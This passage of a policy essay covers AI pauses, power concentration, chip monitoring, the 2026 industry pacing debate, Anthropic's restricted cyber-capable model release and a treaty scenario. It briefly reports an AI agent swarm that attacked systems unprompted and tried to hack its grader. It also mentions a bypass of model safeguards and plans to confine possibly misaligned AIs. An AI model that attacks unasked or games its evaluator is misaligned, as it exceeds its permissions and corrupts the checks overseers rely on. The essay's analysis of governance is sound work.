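Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. Chips are spreading to more countries, and researchers keep publishing ways to train one model across many small sites. Barnett considers both trends hard to reverse. Algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because people won't forget a better method once they know it.

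Training a dangerous model may be the most serious step. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. Before such a model exists, inspectors can concentrate on the largest data centres. Afterwards, they must worry about every small cluster that might hold a copy. Barnett counts even a harmless model as dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a harmful successor. Such a model would also defeat controls on human researchers. AI companies are trying to build such models, so this part of the window could close soon.

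Nobody knows exactly where the points of no return are, so Barnett advises governments to act before they are sure they want a pause. They could start recording where chips are, require new chips to report their location, keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries, and make developers report what their systems can do. These steps would cost far less than a pause and not commit anyone to pausing.

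The warning also applies to governments that only want to slow or steer AI, because Barnett thinks they would need largely the same monitoring as for a full halt. The exception is a government willing to accept much less assurance, and so less safety, for example by relying on legal liability or on companies' reports on their own safety measures. A government could still slow its own companies even if it cannot check on its rivals. But under the payoffs in Carlsmith's example, it should stop waiting once it puts the chance that its rival is also waiting below 46 per cent.

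## How slowing down can concentrate power

A delay needs people to run it. Inspectors have to find out who is training which AI systems, officials have to judge when development may restart, and somebody has to stop anyone who goes ahead during the delay. These powers could be used for other purposes. A delay can also help whoever was ahead when it began. The main worry among states is that one will become the dominant enforcer, while among companies it is that the leaders will slow down together and keep everyone else behind them.

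### Why approving AI can turn into controlling it

Within one country, a regulator can approve a technology without building it. In Carlsmith's description of how this could work for AI, a company that wanted to take a dangerous next step would submit a safety case to a government body that was not itself competing to build AI. The body would study the company's secrets, keep them from competitors, and allow or forbid the step. The companies would keep competing, and the regulator would never own a powerful model. Governments already have this kind of authority over medicines and aircraft, so a domestic AI regulator would give them fairly little new power to abuse.

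Between rival states the arrangement fails, because neither side would trust the body's staff with its secrets. The states could instead share their secrets openly, but the leader would give up its lead in algorithms, and states that share everything are close to running one joint project. Alternatively, a single dominant state or coalition could approve its own work and forbid everyone else's. No secrets would have to cross a border, but the regulator would also be the developer. Either way, the power to approve AI tends to merge with the power to use it. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants reached a similar conclusion in 1946, when they decided that inspecting uranium plants would not work and that an international authority should own them.

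States could also stop all dangerous development and approve nothing. A full stop needs less trust, because checking that a data centre is idle or doing permitted work reveals much less than judging whether a new system is safe. But it has no procedure for ending. Carlsmith wants any delay to include a way of approving the next stage, and that feature pushes towards a single project. People who design a delay may have to choose between one that is hard to end and one that gives somebody a great deal of power.

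This is a tendency, and technology might weaken it, possibly through the AI-assisted evaluation that Carlsmith mentions. If both sides trusted an AI system to read a safety case, report only its verdict and forget the rest, that system could serve as a neutral approver. Nobody has built such a system for adversaries of this kind.

A company that drops out of the race takes no power over anyone. Neither does one that uses up its own lead on safety work, although the race to get that lead may concentrate power. The greater risk comes from making others stop. An international enforcer would have to overcome huge commercial and military incentives, including those of the United States and China. States have used export controls and attacks on nuclear programmes to restrain one another, but Carlsmith expects that restraining AI would take more elaborate and intrusive measures.

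### Watching researchers and chips

A limit on chips would not stop a secret group from improving its algorithms. To be highly confident that nobody was doing so, governments would need surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary", and much scarier than monitoring chips. He thinks this would be true even if AI protected some of the privacy of the people being watched.

Like the system for finding plotters against a government, it would flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. If 100 of the 200,000 people able to improve frontier algorithms worked on a secret project, a system with the same error rates would flag about 2,000 innocent researchers, many of them in foreign countries. It would miss ten of the 100, and those ten might be enough to continue the project.

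Tracking chips is less intrusive, but it has critics too. Advocates of a slowdown often weigh a large risk of catastrophe against a delay that hardly matters on a cosmic scale. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by thedavidsj, argues that this comparison leaves out the means of enforcement. Whoever controlled the world's computing power would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on computers. Such a regime could create a permanent authoritarian society, particularly if governments set it up while democracy was already declining. That future might contain so much suffering that it would be worse than no future at all. The essay concludes that the controls would probably add more danger than they removed.

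Supporters of strict controls often reply that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. thedavidsj answers that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the power station and ignore the people who use its electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so inspectors would have to look at what the users are doing. thedavidsj, who played a leading part in advising the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous uses and leave the rest private, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. thedavidsj still accepts some export controls and rules that require sellers to know their customers.

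This objection is stronger when controls have to cover smaller users of computing power. As long as a dangerous training run needs 10,000 chips, inspectors can concentrate on a few enormous data centres, and the methods that Scher and Thiergart describe would leave nearly all computer users alone. But as algorithms improve, the same run needs fewer chips, and inspectors eventually have to watch universities and small firms. A short delay may therefore need only fairly mild controls, but a long one would need steadily harsher ones, so the essay's warning applies mainly to long delays.

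### Exemptions for the military

A government that stops its companies from developing AI may still let its military continue. According to Carlsmith, Bostrom thinks it plausible that restraint would shift influence over AI from companies to governments, and perhaps especially to militaries. Many people would find this shift natural or even welcome, since voters have some say over governments. How welcome it is also depends on how competent and well-intentioned one expects a given government to be.

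An explicit exemption for military work would take the shift much further. Such exemptions are common in ordinary regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. In a pause, the same exemption would create a monopoly, because only the military could keep improving its AI. Outsiders would have no comparable system with which to check the military's models for hidden loyalties, and rival states would have good reason to doubt that the pause was real.

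This is one way a bad pause could be worse than none. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports a brief pause in many of its scenarios but warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". Enforcing a pause could also do harm, because Bostrom's worry about "turnkey totalitarianism" also applies to a system for finding secret AI research. Its builders might be scrupulous, but any ten-year delay would span at least two American presidential elections, and each new president would inherit the system.

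### Whether a race would concentrate power less

The usual reply is that unrestrained AI development also concentrates power. A company or state that wins a race could seize control by any of the routes Torges describes, and it would do so before courts and legislatures had adapted. A delay would give them time to adapt. Carlsmith adds that even a government that doesn't fear misaligned AI might join an agreement to restrain development, because this would lower the chance that a rival rushes to gain military supremacy.

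So the relevant question is how much danger a delay adds to what a race would bring anyway. Suppose that a delay cuts the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent. Let *a* be the chance that permanent tyranny follows if people survive under the delay, *b* the same chance under a race, and *v* the value of living under that tyranny, on the earlier scale where extinction is 0 and widely shared power is 1. The delay is worthwhile if

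0.9 × (1 − a(1 − v)) > 0.8 × (1 − b(1 − v))

The table shows the highest chance of tyranny at which the delay is still worthwhile. Its last column uses Torges's 23 per cent as the danger from a race.

| Value of permanent tyranny | If a race carries no risk of tyranny | If a race carries a 23% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 43% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 11% | 32% |
| −1 (worse than extinction) | 6% | 26% |

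Counting the danger from the race makes the delay look much better. But someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction should accept only a small increase in the risk of tyranny, from 23 to 26 per cent in the bottom row. This helps to explain why thedavidsj and the advocates of strict controls disagree so sharply. They may agree about the risk from AI but differ about how bad tyranny would be, or how much a global system of chip control would increase the risk of it.

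Extra time also prevents the concentration of power less reliably than it improves safety. Researchers rarely lose knowledge they have gained, so a year of alignment work is unlikely to leave them worse off. Carlsmith points out that the distribution of power can easily get worse during a pause, and that it is harder to say when a society is "ready" than when a technical problem is solved. In five years, a legislature might write good laws on military AI, or a president might fill the courts with allies.

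Carlsmith leaves open whether restraint makes concentration of power more or less likely overall, and thinks the answer is far from obvious for some kinds of restraint. He worries most about plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then makes everyone else slow down. That seems right, since such a plan begins by creating the monopoly that a delay was supposed to prevent. A treaty among equals avoids this problem, though it has other weaknesses.

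Slowing down could also put power in the wrong hands. Democracies lead in AI, and they could lose some or all of their lead by regulating their own companies while authoritarian states did not, or by revealing their methods to get a system approved. Carlsmith would not be surprised if a delay reduced their lead, though in principle it could preserve everyone's relative position. He thinks people who work on AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this risk, sometimes because they consider permanent authoritarian rule a minor problem next to extinction. The obvious remedy is to keep chips away from authoritarian states during the delay, which would reduce this risk but give more power to the coalition that controls the chips.

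### The slowdown that AI companies asked for

Companies raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, and in the autumn of 2026 it became a public dispute. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

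The essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
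3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei hoped that slowing down might give safety researchers an extra year or two before models became critically dangerous. He thought they could now use that time well because current models were advanced enough to learn from.

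Some rivals welcomed the plan, including Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI also agreed to embedded evaluators. Altman accepted that safety cases and monitoring would slow progress but thought they were well worth it. OpenAI had already offered to work with other frontier companies with or without government support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

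The White House opposed a slowdown. Two days after the chief executives called for one, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He did not want to give up an edge over China. He and his allies dismissed the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), and a divided Congress was doing little.

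Yet on 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The Accord does not directly slow anyone down, but it might make a later slowdown easier to check. Görgen's objection that no public authority will see the audits still applies.

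Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. His proposed speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), whereas Anthropic itself waits 14 days.

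The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the second proposal, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI needs six more generations to become extremely dangerous once it is improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is at least within the year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can continue the work during each wait.

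The rival plan from Altman and Brockman, for agreed levels of capability, needs some way of measuring how capable a model is. As Constantin reports, they suggest perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

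A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreed limit would forbid companies to go below a set level until they had the right safeguards.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticised this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), though he also published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. He argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Such training could make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his objection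 is sound. A limit on perplexity would restrain companies that rely on ever larger models of text and favour those with the most skill and computing power for reinforcement learning.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a National Public Radio (NPR) report, Allyn (2026) describes the critics' main charge that if the largest companies slow down together, they could consolidate their power just as many other firms are trying to catch up. Amodei gives the critics some support in his first essay, where he promises that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

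Restrictions that every large company welcomes sometimes serve those companies. In 1969 American cigarette makers offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked Congress for an exemption from competition law so that they could do it together. Congress banned the advertisements itself, and the companies saved the money they had been spending to take customers from one another. AI companies could save far more if they agreed not to outspend each other on training. Their safety concerns could still be valid, as concerns about cigarette advertising were, but support from rival chief executives is poor evidence that a slowdown would be costly to their companies. Investors did not seem worried either. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the second essay.

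Competition law is the main obstacle to a private agreement. American courts are very suspicious of agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a good motive is not a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Courts could rule the same way on an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

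*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and suggests how companies could hold safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Companies can share safety research or jointly ask for a law without much legal risk, and if Congress sets a speed limit, they don't need an exemption to obey it. An exemption is most useful for letting companies choose the limit themselves, which is also the arrangement they could most easily abuse.

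Dave Karpf objects to self-regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race, was preparing to sell shares, and proposes rules that all benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring the testing and auditing Anthropic already does would cost its competitors more than Anthropic. Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs that pay around $400,000. Evaluators paid a fifth of that for the same work would soon apply to join the company, and evaluators paid as much would depend on money from people with a stake in Anthropic. Supervisors inside banks are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without such government backing, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop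 the fraud at the energy company Enron.

Allyn's critics fear that a slowdown would burden or exclude small firms, but Karpf wants tougher government enforcement, which could burden those firms more. Karpf objects to a slowdown that the leaders design and supervise. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection because they call for legislation. In the passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states may exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company that has carelessly caused harm. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, was a little more accommodating to the industry because it allowed a sufficiently strong federal law to override state laws on the same safety matters.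 Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points, but thinks that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence.

### What each measure binds

Whether the leaders gain from a slowdown depends on how it works. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If an agreement caps capability and the leader has already reached the cap, the follower catches up in six months but cannot overtake the leader. If the agreement instead halves everyone's speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's present position, and the leader can sell a better product for twice as long.

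A waiting period can shrink or preserve the leader's advantage, depending on which developers it covers. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule for the whole industry would restrain only the leader. If each wait set the leader back the full 14 days, a six-month lead would last for about 13 generations of models. With the 60 to 90 days proposed for the law, it would last for only two or three. But if the law applied the wait to every large developer's new models, it would slow followers too, and the lead would mostly survive.

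| Measure | Whom it binds | Likely effect on firms that are behind |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies that volunteer | Little, unless its standards later become law for everyone |
| Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies | None on small firms, and a modest cost to large ones |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Slightly easier to catch up |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies | Easier to catch up if only the leader waits, otherwise little change |
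| Agreed levels of capability | Whoever reaches a level | Easier to draw level, but not to overtake |
| The same slowdown for everyone | Every developer | Each lead lasts longer |
| Chip export controls | Foreign developers | Harder for Chinese firms to compete |

On this evidence, the criticism that a slowdown protects the leaders applies only weakly to what companies have done so far, because their measures mostly restrict the companies that adopt them, and only lightly. It applies much more strongly to a uniform limit on the speed of the whole industry, and most strongly if the companies agree on that limit in private. It also applies to some extent to export controls, which Amodei wants to keep, because they shield American companies from competition, whatever their effect on security.

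Fixed costs are a greater threat to smaller developers. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $4 million a year, which is trivial for Anthropic but would take 40 per cent of the budget of a firm that spends $10 million. Such a firm does not train frontier models today, so a law for frontier companies would not apply to it. That could change if the law defined a dangerous model by its capabilities. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $28 million in two years, and rules written for the largest companies would begin to apply to firms of ordinary size. Exempting those firms to protect competition would let them build the same models that the law barred the largest companies from building.

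A threshold based on computing power has the opposite fault. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that. A speed limit with the same definition could exempt some of the leading company's best models while restricting a less efficient rival's.

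The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, interprets Amodei's plan as requiring inspectors inside the developer, tests before release, and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. An open-weight developer could admit inspectors and pass tests, at some expense, but it could not withdraw a model that thousands of people had already copied. A rule requiring that models can be withdrawn would in effect ban powerful open-weight models, and companies that sell access to closed ones, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would have fewer cheap competitors.

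Such a rule has a safety justification, because nobody can repair or recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. But a rule that applied only in democracies would not remove the danger, because China already leads in open-weight models. Leavy reports that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months. American developers would have to stop releasing open models, and their customers, especially in poorer countries, could switch to Chinese ones. American companies that keep their weights private would then be better protected from rivals at home than from rivals abroad, so they would have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want the rule extended to China.

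## Giving a few users a dangerous capability first

A developer that expects a dangerous capability to spread can give defenders a head start. For example, if its AI is good at breaking into computers, the developer can offer it first to the people who maintain important software, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have anything similar. This gives the developer and its chosen users a short monopoly and delays access for everyone else.

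The arrangement works if defenders finish the most important repairs before somebody outside the group can match the capability. They can start once a developer has the capability or can clearly see it coming. Unlike industry-wide pacing, this doesn't need rivals to slow down, but somebody has to decide who gets access first.

### Using the interval to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that a single attack might kill millions. But she thinks trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely is a mistake, because the cost of matching any fixed level of capability falls fast, even though the best model costs more to train each year. Within a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip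 can often do what once needed a world-class data centre.

Toner imagines what would have happened if bomb-makers had needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of it. The Knight First Amendment Institute also credits the need for enriched uranium for whatever success nuclear controls have had. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged more work on adaptation, because restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows, and they block good uses as well as bad ones.

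The buffer ends at different times for different people. Better algorithms might let a rival with a tenth of the original compute catch up in a year or two, but a thief who copies the model's weights may need only days.

Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open versions of a new capability and by testing early enough to anticipate dangerous abilities. Governments and companies would use the time to train the operators of power and water systems, build better defensive tools and plan for recovery after an attack. To defend against biological weapons, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

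Toner doesn't promise this will be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. Defending against biological attacks may be especially hard, as Amodei warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, because attackers have a strong advantage. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months or years to test and manufacture. Toner also excludes AI takeover from the argument. A head start for users is little help against a system that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

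Who gets the head start can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose that defenders with access repair half of their remaining flaws every six months, and that defenders without access repair none. If a share c of important software is covered for T months, the share of flaws left at the end is

1 − c + c × 0.5^(T/6)

| Share of software covered | Flaws left after 12 months | Flaws left after 24 months |
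|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 53% |
| 90% | 33% | 16% |

Giving early access to the maintainers of nine-tenths of the software, rather than half, does more good here than doubling the head start. The number of organisations with access matters less than which software they maintain, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the repair.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

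On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would withhold a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to give the industry time to prepare.

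Anthropic chose the first 40 users but did not name them, and they included the US National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. The government soon influenced the choice too. The White House objected on security grounds when Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power, but Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company as replying, "Compute is not a constraint".

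The programme grew anyway a month later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June after talks with the government, announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

The model found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Many important programs are open-source, meaning anyone may use and change their code, and small teams often maintain them. The Cloud Security Alliance counts 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 281 such projects, which had repaired 97, or 6 per cent. They had repaired a larger share of the most serious flaws, 75 of 530, by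 Anthropic's count, which longform.social reproduces. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to write repairs.

Those 75 repairs took about six and a half weeks. At that pace, fixing the other 455 serious flaws would take nine more months, and fixing the 827 that Anthropic still planned to report would take another 16. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June. The pace may have risen, since maintainers had only just received many of the reports, but it would need to at least double for them to finish before those models arrived.

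Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos completed expert-level security tasks more than 70 per cent of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). That result shows Mythos was strong, but doesn't establish that it was better than other models. If Schneier is right, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other tools, and the chosen users' head start was shorter than it looked.

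### What excluded countries said, and how access widened

Many of the complaints came from Europe. The Next Web reports that no European government had access, and that euro-area finance ministers met to discuss this. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank warned banks that the model could speed up attacks on them. Startmag's *Why European banks fear Claude Mythos from Anthropic* reports that by then large American banks were rushing to fix thousands of flaws and Japan had gained access.

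British banks were still waiting for access to the model at the end of May, although the UK government had been testing it since April. The EU's cybersecurity agency had received access by mid-June. GARP (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued that purely national approaches would fail because banks are so closely connected. An American bank that has repaired its own systems can still lose money if attackers shut down a European bank that owes it payments.

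Anthropic's announcement of 2 June gave no date for a general release. The company said release would depend on safeguards against misuse that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built. But about a week later it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the public.

Three days after that, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen the method reveal only minor flaws, which other public models could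 also find.

Fable 5.1 has been on general sale since 1 September. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, it is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1, except that it refuses risky security requests or passes them to another model. Also on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but at first reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

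At least one rival seems to have reached a similar level within five months of April. The date is uncertain because "critical" on OpenAI's scale may not mean as capable as Mythos. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic released the full capability to the public. In late August, both joined more than 100 other organisations in warning that defenders had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

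### Weaknesses in cryptography

The same two companies later had to decide what to do with a dangerous discovery. In July, Anthropic had openly published two improved attacks, one on a digital signature scheme and one on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. But in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

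The two companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

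Secrecy hinders defenders less here than it would have in the Mythos case, because a bank can replace its old encryption without knowing the flaw, while a maintainer has to know what is wrong with a program to repair it. However, nobody can tell how much time is left. The weaknesses have always existed, so another country may find them next week or may have found them years ago. New encryption also can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

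The government asked for a delay as well as secrecy. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been warning officials privately since the summer. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a later Reuters report that the NSA has already shut the research down. The agency has proposed rules for any future work that would require researchers to have security clearances and give the NSA a "first look" at their findings.

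The companies' statement endorses the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is probably true, although a pause leaves less for spies to steal. Giving the NSA the first look is harder to defend, because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could exploit a flaw as long as others don't know about it.

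Outsiders have had to guess at the details. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid. Cloudflare, an internet company, also received a briefing, but Soghoian understands that the independent experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. One programmer tried to work out from the NSA's advice which algorithm was broken. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), conflicting warnings confused even security experts, and Bitcoin's price plunged. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that disable important systems.

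### Signs that temporary access is becoming permanent

The easiest sign to check is the lack of an end date, and the special access to Mythos Preview never had one. According to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company replaced the original arrangement in October with three standing levels of access, which also cover future models. Qualified security teams can now apply instead of waiting for an invitation, which is fairer, but the announcement gives no date or condition for ending the special access. A government could set an expiry date from the start, based on when it expects rivals to catch up, and require a public justification for any extension.

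Another sign is that the holders choose users for commercial or political reasons. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the 11 outside launch partners, also sell Mythos Preview through their cloud services. But they maintain some of the world's most important software too, so their inclusion is weak evidence of a commercial motive. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic turned away a competitor whose software met Anthropic's own test of affecting 100 million people.

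Political favour is harder to detect. Lawfare warns that passing a government review with unknown standards may depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". Companies and voters can't judge whether officials apply a rule fairly if nobody publishes it.

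The arrangement is also failing if it leaves out the most important defenders, or if those with access can't keep up with repairs. A decision-maker should ask what share of critical software it covers and how many known flaws remain unfixed. If access grows but repairs do not, a longer monopoly won't help much. Anthropic offered $100 million in use of its model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model can help write repairs, but with only 6 per cent of reported flaws fixed, overworked maintainers probably needed a larger share of the money.

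Finally, the gap between insiders and the public may grow. It had almost closed for most purposes by September, when the public could buy nearly the same model insiders had. It remains for security work, and the developer's own staff may have something even stronger. To limit the gap, Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case.

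Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the cryptographic weaknesses are, plan to finish replacing their encryption by mid-2027, while Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030. AI companies can probably upgrade faster than hospitals and power stations, but if they are hurrying because of what they know, everyone else could be exposed for three and a half years longer.

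## Agreements designed to delay without creating a monopoly

An agreement between governments could gain years, compared with the months gained by giving defenders early access, but whoever ran it might end up controlling the technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026, describes a "Plan A" meant to avoid this. Under the plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. American leaders make only good decisions, while other countries behave as the group expects they really would, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

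Daniel Kokotajlo and his five co-authors on Plan A see a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt it or something like it, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with him. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments do adopt such a plan.

### How Plan A would work

In the late 2020s, after several more alarming AI incidents, the United States offers China a joint set of rules. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race. Both countries stop training new models for a time and declare where their chips are.

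They then take joint control of the supply of new chips, which comes from only a few factories. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres that use as much electricity as a whole power station produces. The paper estimates that investigators would find 98.5 per cent of all chips this way. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can check what the other is doing.

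Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, similarly estimates that governments could verify data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Its outlook for verifying AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, is much less hopeful.

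Training resumes in the early 2030s. The existing companies still do the work, but under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause, when their AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The authors think people could confine such systems well enough to use them safely even if they were misaligned. For example, the data centres' network connections would be so slow that stealing a model's weights over them would take decades. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

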